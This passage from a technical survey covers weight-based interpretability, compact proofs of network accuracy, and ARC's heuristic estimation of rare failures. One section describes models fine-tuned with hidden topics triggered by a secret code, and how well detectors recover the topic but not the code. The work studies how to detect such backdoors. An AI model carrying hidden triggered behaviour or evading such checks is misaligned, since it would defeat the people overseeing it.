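Later work has relied on activations even more. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that weights alone do not reveal which components a model uses, and they tie each component to a feature in the activations. They split single matrices of models with up to 8 billion parameters, and all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. To check whether components are meaningful, they gave a language model five text snippets, four of which activate the same component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On the 8-billion-parameter model, their method scored 57% and VPD 22%, compared with 20% for guessing. A competitor ran this test and applied VPD to one matrix at a time, so it may understate what VPD could do, but it suggests that VPD will not scale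 up without changes.

Cao and colleagues also recovered parts of the mechanism GPT-2 small uses to identify who receives something in a sentence with two names. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the expected attention pattern. Agreement with an independent result is a better check than a plausible label, but other researchers had originally mapped this mechanism by running the model.

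### Reading what fine-tuning changed

Developers often adapt an existing model by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on specialized data. An analyst who has both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, keeps this difference simple by fixing the original weights and adding to each matrix only a sum of a few terms of the form uvᵀ.

An analyst can read these parts directly by listing the words that a change promotes, since the model's output layer assigns a score to every word for any direction u. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on three adapters trained to play a text-based household game. In all three, most of the game's command words ranked first for some layer and direction, so the lists did not show what distinguished one adapter from another. An analyst who checks many layers and directions, with both signs, will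 find an impressive match somewhere by chance.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) assumes that the main directions of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning. It measures how strongly the running model's activations point along those directions. The directions come from the weights, but the monitoring is dynamic.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They fine-tuned a model in 4,760 different ways, each time teaching it to bring up a particular topic only if the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained a LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these cases so that the modified model would name its hidden topic when asked, and tested it on the other 100. With Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the answers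 scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Answers without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses based on the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

The model in this experiment runs without the secret code, so the method does not need an input that triggers the behaviour. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works mainly from the weights or from the activations. They also report two failures. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories. When they trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, none of 100 answers was right in any of five models.

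Goel and colleagues suggest that finding the code may be harder in principle. For example, a program might print "yes" only for a password with a certain scrambled form. Someone who reads the program can see at once that it may print "yes", but would have to undo the scrambling to find the password. The code in their experiment had only three digits, so a tester who knew the format could have tried all 1,000 possibilities, but a real secret could be much longer.

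Two purely dynamic methods look for signs of what fine-tuning was for in text that need not be related to it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text, and *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens. Dynamic analysis therefore does not always require input related to the fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning has a narrow purpose that also affects how the model handles unrelated text.

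### Networks that read other networks

Researchers can train a classifier to recognise patterns in a network's weights without working out what the weights mean. They collect many trained networks, label each with a property of interest, such as the class of images it was trained on (*The Reference Matters*, 2026), and train the classifier to predict the label from the weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) reviews this field. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes a common design, which multiplies a weight matrix X by a set of learned vectors U and passes the result XU to a classifier. One difficulty is that swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, changes X but not what the network computes, so the classifier has to learn to treat both versions as equivalent.

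*W2T* (2026) predicts from LoRA weights which facial features, bird traits or emotions the training data contained, and how accurately the adapted model will answer school science questions. Kabra and colleagues cite a 2020 result in which simple statistics of the weights explained at least 98% of the variation in accuracy among small networks. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that accurate predictions will require more advanced methods than such statistics.

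Kabra and colleagues fed the raw weights of tiny transformers, with about 2,000 parameters each, to a language model with 3 billion parameters. They first had it predict what a small network's feedforward step would lead to. Its predictions were right 45% of the time, the same score it could get by ignoring that step's weights. They then used the language model only for the multiplications, in five passes, and left the rest to ordinary code. This version predicted the output of unseen transformers with 99% accuracy.

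Running the transformer would always have given the right answer, so the experiment matters only as evidence that a language model can extract numbers from weights. Kabra and colleagues also trained a version to answer questions about anomalies in the weights, to help detect planted behaviour. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) sets a similar task with the weights written out as text, and compares the task to reading a program.

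These classifiers are static in the sense that they need no inputs to the network they examine. But researchers measure the classifiers' accuracy on a sample of networks, usually made in the same way as those in the training collection. Coverage is therefore still a problem, but over networks rather than inputs. A classifier that is right about 99 of 100 held-out networks may be wrong about one that a developer trained by a new method.

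### Is there a short description to find?

All these methods are meant to produce an explanation of a network that is much shorter than its weights, but some critics doubt that one exists. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in 2024 that training builds networks largely from what he calls computationally irreducible processes, whose results nobody can predict with much less work than carrying them out. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott of the Center for AI Safety wrote in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte of weights briefly enough for a person to grasp.

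Nearly all possible sets of weights have no description much shorter than the weights themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can have such a description. Trained weights are a special case, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network can do well on new data only by picking up regularities, which make a short description possible.

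That does not mean a person could understand the description. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but harder to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the further assumption that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn. They present it as a conjecture and hold that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

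The decompositions give the critics some support. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, each component consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 10,000 in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they describe. The decomposition of GPT-2 small has at least eight times as many numbers as the original matrices. The account of a single token is short, with 205 components, but a model reduced to such components predicts text only as well as the original did after 12% of its training.

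An analyst may not need a complete account of what a network computes. A network that has memorised a telephone directory has no short full description, because the numbers follow no rule, but the statement that it looks up a name and returns a number is still short, true and useful. Researchers recovered the stray pixels in the digit networks and the hidden topics in Qwen3 without understanding the rest of those networks. A developer who learns that a model has a hidden topic can investigate it and confirm the finding by running the model.

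A reading that finds no hidden behaviour is harder to use, because running the network cannot confirm that such behaviour is absent. A reading can also miss things. The adapter that named topics well failed on news stories, which it had not seen in training. To guarantee that nothing was missed, an analyst would need a limit on how much the parts left out of the description could change the output.

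## Can an understanding of a network's mechanism be turned into a proof?

Compact proofs put a bound on how much the unexplained parts of a network could change its output. Researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation of how it works, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and tested it on small transformers that find the largest number in a list.

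### Explanations as hints

Suppose that, according to an explanation, a network behaves almost like a simpler, idealised one. For some input, the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above every other answer, and the program can prove that each of the real network's scores is within 2 points of the idealised score. The right answer then leads by at least 1 point in the real network, so the real network gets this input right. The share of inputs for which this argument works is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

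The program must be sound, meaning that it never returns a bound above the true accuracy, whatever weights and explanation it receives. A false explanation only lowers the bound, perhaps to zero, because it makes the idealised network differ too much from the real one. The explanation is just a hint about where to look for a proof, so it doesn't matter who supplied it or how they found it.

Two programs can compute a valid lower bound on a network's accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. One always returns 0, which is correct and takes almost no computation. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which usually takes far too much computation. A good explanation should allow a high bound with much less computation than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations for accuracy,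 by how tight the bound is, and for simplicity, by how little computation it takes.

The full proof has two parts. The first is a general argument, written by people, that the program's answer is a valid lower bound for every network of a certain design. The second is the record of a computer running the program on one network's weights. This record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so researchers measure that length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

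### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has about 8,300 parameters, a single attention step and no feedforward layer. On average, they answer correctly for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The output scores of such a network depend on three components, and an analyst can use the weights to calculate each one separately. The QK circuit gives each number in the sequence a score that determines how much attention it receives. The OV circuit determines how each number raises or lowers the scores of the 64 possible answers, and this effect is proportional to the attention the number receives. A direct path adds a contribution from the last number alone, without using attention.

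The attention scores depend mainly on a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the network might attend to. All the rows are nearly the same, and the scores rise steadily from left to right. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 41 times as much weight as 47. The OV table has its largest entries on the diagonal, except for numbers below about 7, so attending to 50 mostly raises the score of the answer 50. The network therefore finds the largest number by giving larger numbers much more attention and copying what it attends to. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

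### From sequences to triples

Running the network on every sequence proves its exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues found a much shorter proof by showing that the network's results on sequences with at most three different numbers determine its results on all the others.

Take the sequence (50, 7, 12, 31) and any wrong answer. Each number in the sequence contributes its attention weight, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, multiplied by its support for the right answer over the wrong one. The right answer wins if these contributions add up to more than zero. Let A be the combined contribution of the largest number, 50, and the last number, 31, and let B₇ and B₁₂ be the other two contributions. Then

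A + B₇ + B₁₂ = ½(A + 2B₇) + ½(A + 2B₁₂)

The two brackets are the totals for (50, 7, 7, 31) and (50, 12, 12, 31). If the network gets both of these right, both brackets are positive for every wrong answer, so it also gets (50, 7, 12, 31) right. This argument ignores the small effects of position, which the proof handles by assuming the least favourable order.

The program then has to check only combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other number. There are at most 64³ (262,144) of these, and this limit stays the same for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. They also trained 604 networks on other versions of the task. For sequences of 20 numbers, an exhaustive check would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%.

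Random sampling suggests that these networks are right about 99.5% of the time, so a test gives a better estimate of average accuracy than the proof does. But the proof identifies a set of sequences on which the network is certain to be right, even if an adversary chooses among them. It establishes nothing about the other 11.6% of sequences, which number about 10^35, so a bound of 88.4% is not enough for a property that must never fail.

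### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

The cubic proof uses little of the explanation. To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues wanted to check only pairs of numbers. A number well below the largest gets little attention, so their program can treat all such numbers as if they were the most harmful one. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as wrong.

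Bounding parts of the calculation separately can make the overall bound much looser than necessary. Suppose one part contributes m, the largest number, which ranges from 0 to 63, and another contributes −m. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate worst cases, 0 and −63, gives −63. The program can avoid this by calculating how the first part depends on m on average and moving that amount into the second part before bounding them. In the shorter proofs, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

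Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for lists of four, with operation counts rounded to powers of two.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check triples (cubic) | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without moving averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
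| Check pairs, with a simplified attention table | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, but without multiplying out the matrices behind the table | 2 million | 31.6% |

Most of the reduction in proof length comes from the step to triples, which depends mainly on the network's design. Using the rest of the explanation makes the proof 16 times shorter but lowers the bound by 25 percentage points, which would not be worthwhile for a network this small. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are 100,000 times as many triples as pairs, so an analyst might have to use the shorter proof.

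The simplified table replaces all 64 rows with multiples of a single pattern. This does not reduce the total computation in this experiment, because the program still has to multiply out the full OV table. Gross and colleagues did not find a way to bound the copying step with less computation, and they take this as a sign that they do not fully understand how the network copies.

They also found evidence that the bound measures how well an explanation fits. Among proofs that use the simplified table, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose attention table was closer to a single pattern. For one type of proof, this closeness explained 41% of the variation between networks. The comparison has to be between proofs of the same kind, because across all 102 strategies, proofs that use more of the explanation leave out more of the network to be shorter, and so tend to have worse bounds.

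All these proofs treat the network as if it calculated with real numbers. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the effect of rounding but have not done this.

### Errors without a pattern

When the program replaces a table with a simpler one, it has to bound the effect of the difference between them. This difference is small but looks like noise, and Gross and colleagues call it a structureless error. Without a pattern to use, the program has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, and this worst-case estimate becomes more pessimistic at every step.

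For example, suppose a layer calculates each of its outputs from 100 values, using weights of 0.1 or −0.1 in no particular order. The explanation's estimate of each value is off by 0.1, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In the worst case, all the errors push the output in the same direction, and it is off by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the signs of the errors are unrelated to the signs of the weights, most of the errors cancel, and the output is typically off by √100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. After four such layers, the typical error is still about 0.1, but the worst-case bound has grown to 1,000. If the right answer leads by 5 points, the proof fails after two layers, when the bound reaches 10, even though the network may never make a mistake.

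The attention table in the real networks is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each one and looked at the product of the four remainders. In the network they studied most closely, no two entries in the same row of this product differ by more than 1.85. On the same scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 7, so the leftover hardly matters. But a program that wants to save work has to bound the difference without calculating the whole product, and the methods they tried gave very different results:

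| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Calculate the product in full | 1.85 |
| Calculate the most that the product can stretch any vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply the most that each of the four matrices can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Carry a bound on differences within rows through the four matrices | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 |

The last two methods need the least compute, which grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The attention scores for 0 and 63 differ by about 440, so a possible error of 2,732 makes the proof worthless. With a bound of 97, the proof can still guarantee about 30% accuracy. A better method multiplies out some of the matrices and lowers the bound to 5.67.

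An analyst can always fall back on multiplying this network's matrices, because nothing comes between them. In a deeper network, ReLU or softmax steps separate the layers, so there is no single product to calculate. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors fail to build up in a network. If they are right, an analyst could understand everything meaningful about a network and still be unable to write a short proof.

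### Adding with rectangles

The transformers in the first experiment had no feedforward layer, but most language models have one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to networks that have this layer. These networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Each has 512 ReLU units. Earlier researchers had explained the feedforward layer's inputs and outputs, but had found the connection between them only by trying all the inputs.

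Yip and colleagues discovered that the units work together to approximate the area under a curve. Each unit supplies one rectangle, whose width and height depend on its weights, and the sum of the rectangles is close to the integral

∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network has learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

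This turns a question about a network into one about how well rectangles approximate an area. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from the point where a rectangle has the correct height, the rectangle's height differs from the curve's by at most 2d. Adding up these errors takes one pass through the units and gives a limit on the total error that holds for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues apply this to the part of ReLU that is not a weighted sum, and handle the rest separately.

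In Yip and colleagues' main network, the guaranteed limit on the relative error is between 48% and 70% for the four frequencies. Trying every input shows that the real error is only 3% to 5%. A naive bound that ignores the explanation gives 85%, so the explanation helps, but the limit is still more than ten times the real error. A rectangle that is too wide often has a neighbour that is too narrow, and their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so they have to assume it does not happen. Their guarantee also covers only the error of one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network.

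### Choosing between explanations

Compact proofs have been more successful at exposing gaps in explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that take two ways of rearranging five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had reverse-engineered networks of this kind and reached different conclusions.

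Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which combines parts of the other two. It implies that the network has a symmetry, which is easier to see when the task is addition. If the score for an answer c depends only on c − a − b, then every pair of inputs a and b produces the same list of scores, only shifted. An idealised network with this exact symmetry is right about every pair if it is right about one, so a single forward pass is enough to check it. The program then bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one, and counts the pairs for which the correct answer's lead in the idealised network is larger than that bound.

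Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. They found that many of these networks did not work as the explanation describes. In some, for example, the sum that creates the symmetry lacked some of its terms. Among the 55 networks without such a defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

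Wu and colleagues also wrote a program based on one of the earlier explanations, which says that each unit treats certain groups of rearrangements alike. Its bound was 0% for all 100 networks. The earlier evidence for that explanation came from altering networks and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that cannot work in the way the explanation describes, and got similar results. This suggests that alterations are a weaker test than a proof. But a bound of 0% does not refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues agree that this one is partly right, and acknowledge that their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

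### Circuits with guarantees

General-purpose verifiers can also check an explanation directly, usually one that attributes a behaviour to a circuit within the network. Researchers normally test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit agrees with the full network across a continuous region of inputs, such as all small changes to an image. The method places the network and a copy of the circuit side by side, gives both the same input, and uses a verifier to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount.

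A weakness of the usual test is that it sets the rest of the network to constant values, and a circuit may match the network only for those values. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer a second guarantee, which covers any values the rest of the network could take on inputs from a given region.

Hadad and colleagues' simplest algorithm for finding a small circuit starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove that the circuit agrees with the network. Even if it continues until no single part can be removed, the circuit may still be larger than necessary. Suppose a circuit has three parts that output x₂, x₁ and x₁, each 0 or 1, and the network's answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the answer is always x₂. Removing any one part can make the answer wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it right.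 Their paper also gives algorithms that rule out such cases but need more calls to the verifier.

The approach was tested on image classifiers with the verifier α,β-CROWN. Circuits found by sampling stopped agreeing with the network after even tiny changes to the input, whereas the new circuits are proved to agree throughout the region. This is useful evidence that ordinary circuit tests can mislead. However, the verifier is used to support the explanation, and the explanation doesn't reduce the computation needed for verification as it does in compact proofs. The verifier still has to analyse the whole network as well as the circuit, so the method is limited to small regions and to networks the verifier can handle.

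### How far the method has reached

The accuracy guarantees from compact proofs all concern networks with one attention step or one hidden layer, trained on a task that a few lines of code can perform exactly. Yip and colleagues analysed a feedforward layer with about 131,000 weights, but their result bounds only that layer's error. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) moves towards language models. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one list of features for all of a network's layers. The verifier calculates the crosscoder's errors from layer to layer to bound how far the network's final activations can be from those the features predict. Turning this guarantee about activations into one about the model's text would take further work.

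The method could in principle apply to any property with a precise specification, but explaining the network cannot provide a missing specification. Someone also has to find the explanation and translate it into a program. Gross and colleagues needed many pages of mathematics for a network with 8,300 parameters, although they could then reuse the programs on hundreds of similar networks. Explanations of language models are much less complete, and nobody has proved a limit on the error of a decomposition such as VPD.

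Gross and colleagues reply that these are difficulties in understanding networks rather than in proving things about them, and that bounds will improve as interpretability does. That seems right for the copying step they could not explain and for the networks that did not fit the explanation of Wu and colleagues. It is less convincing for structureless errors, because they suspect there may be nothing further to understand about them. If so, better interpretability would not be enough, and they suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of bounding the worst case.

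## Can a calculated estimate replace a proof?

A proof has to allow for the worst way a network's unexplained errors could combine, while an estimate can assume that errors without a known pattern cancel about as well as random ones do. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues for such estimates. ARC, which does theoretical research on AI safety, supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks.

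### Independent until shown otherwise

ARC's method treats quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection, and then revises the estimate. Suppose a, b and c are each true half the time, and we want to know how often this formula is true:

(a and b) and (b and c)

If a, b and c are independent and each is true half the time, then each bracket in the formula (a and b) and (b and c) is true a quarter of the time. Treating the brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the whole formula. But b appears in both brackets, so the formula is true only when all three variables are true, and taking this into account raises the estimate to 1/8.

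ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. Mathematicians already reason this way. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but most mathematicians expect it, because nobody has found a reason for one digit to appear more often than the others. Proving that no such reason exists is much harder. ARC thinks proofs about large networks are hard in the same way, because they would have to rule out every hidden interaction between the parts.

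ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation of the small transformer that finds the largest number in a list. It roughly follows the proof that checks triples, but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

### Counting surprise in bits

Surprise accounting is ARC's way of measuring how good an explanation is. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total for an explanation is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning the number of things that happened to work out, plus the surprise that remains once we accept it.

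ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates, and a final OR gate combines the results. Some of the wires have NOT gates. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each combination, so the surprise is one bit per output, or 256 bits in total.

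An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noting that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, and each TRUE then carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. Where the inputs enter, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate, and further along either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree. If we know nothing else about the gates, the signals that reach the final OR have a correlation of −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. There are 15 pairs of wires, so the pattern takes 15 bits to describe, only slightly fewer than it saves.

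Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Since "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", the bottom half is the negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true. Accounting for the seven pairs of gates takes seven bits, after which no surprise remains.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
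|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Only the last explanation is a proof. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and attaching a negated copy, so there is no more structure to find. For other systems, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a lookup table can be the best explanation of a network that has memorised a telephone directory.

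### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The method works only if surprising behaviour always has an explanation that someone could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics, and the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. In a reversible circuit, every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so anyone can work backwards from the output to the input.

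Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

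Property P would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. We would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of none is roughly 10^−445. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it for some reason that fits into a short π.

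ARC first considered ordinary circuits and the property "outputs 1 for every input". That version failed because many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, so having the property is no coincidence. A verifier could also do well without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Deep random reversible circuits, by contrast, seem to behave like random permutations of the set of possible inputs, and finding a violation of P by sampling takes about 2^n runs.

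Without the 99% figure, the conjecture would almost certainly be false. Consider a circuit that flips its last n bits unless its first n bits satisfy a given logic formula. It has property P exactly when the formula has no solution. If V accepted only circuits with P, every unsolvable formula would have a short proof of its unsolvability, which most complexity theorists do not believe. V may therefore accept some circuits without P, so in this report's terms it is complete, given the right advice, but not sound.

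Such a verifier would check heuristic arguments as a proof checker checks proofs. Its existence would also be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a system. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and ARC writes that it might lose faith that networks are explainable. If the conjecture is true, that would settle less, because the advice could exist without anyone being able to find it. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

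*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) looks for random neural networks that could replace the circuits. Using an approximation for wide networks, it shows that the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function (the non-linear step, such as ReLU) averages zero over normally distributed values. ReLU is never negative and averages about 0.4. By the paper's formula, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and further layers push it towards 1, so a deep random ReLU network produces very similar outputs for all inputs. Subtracting the average from ReLU, or using the function tanh, makes the correlation fall towards zero.

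Dunbar and Aaronson also state a version of the conjecture for networks with n inputs and n outputs, and take no position on whether it is true. The property they treat as rare is that no input of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. There are 2^n such inputs, and each has a 1 in 2^n chance of doing so. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37% of random networks should have the property by chance, so no verifier can accept all of those and still reject 99% of random networks. The property would be rare if it concerned only half of the outputs.

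### Matching sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does, which makes progress easier to measure. Averaging the network's outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's *Competing with sampling* presents the "matching sampling principle", according to which a calculation that uses a suitable explanation can always do as well with the same amount of computation.

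More exactly, for every network architecture M there should be an estimator G. For any parameters θ, there should be an explanation π, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every error tolerance ε, G takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfies

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average output for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the output's variance

The context c is a randomly chosen part of the input, and the average output for c is taken over the rest of the input. Without c, π could simply contain the answer.

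G must also be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not defined formally. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview, explains it as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose we check 1,000 of the numbers up to 2^30 and find that 600 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling would put the share for the whole range at 60%. A mechanistic estimator starts at 50%, corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked, and arrives at 50.00001%. The estimate moves further from 50% only if someone supplies a reason.

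ARC wants this because a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and it wants an estimate that stays accurate even then. A result of 600 out of 1,000 is still strong evidence that the share is above half. But ARC believes that if the share really were 60%, a short argument would explain why, and the estimator could use that argument.

### Random networks

The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of ordinary feedforward networks when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Its method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the distribution by its cumulants and passes these through the network instead of individual inputs. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the variances and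 covariances, and higher orders describe how the distribution differs from a normal one.

The mean output of the earlier network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) can be calculated without running any inputs through it. If x follows a standard normal distribution, each hidden unit has a mean of 0.399, so the mean of y is 0.798. In a deeper network, the values after the first layer are no longer normal, so at each ReLU layer the algorithm uses polynomial approximations to estimate the new cumulants from the old ones, up to a chosen order K.

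A network's width, n, is the number of units in each layer. The covariance between two different units shrinks as n grows, but a unit's variance does not, so an approximation that works for pairs of units fails for single ones. Wu and colleagues correct for this by treating single units more precisely. With this correction and a related one, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K. When they removed both, the error no longer shrank with width. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that ARC had described cumulant propagation in 2022 but found the necessary details only after it set out to beat sampling.

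Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently small errors, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current code, steps that add few operations take up most of the running time.

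### Trained networks

The results are much weaker for trained networks, whose weights have a structure that random weights lack. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because their algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights.

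ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work there, because the largest cumulants need not be low-order. ARC instead uses an explanation π that contains the coefficients of a polynomial approximating the network. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no complete solution.

*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, shows that calculated estimates are still limited even for very small networks. It collects trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. One has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC would consider merely matching sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough". Compact proofs gave useful bounds for networks with 8,300 parameters, but those networks had a simpler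 design and a mechanism that researchers largely understood.

### Estimating very rare failures

ARC wants to beat sampling mainly because sampling cannot measure very rare failures. In ARC's simplest example, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability from about three million runs, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 runs.

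An estimator that only matches the accuracy of sampling is not enough to replace a proof. For an event with a small probability p, the squared error of sampling is about p/N with N samples, and that of always answering "zero" is p². Always answering "zero" is therefore at least as accurate as sampling for any event rarer than one in N. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* identifies this as the real difficulty with rare events, because a trivial guess is already very accurate in absolute terms. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in every case will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit.

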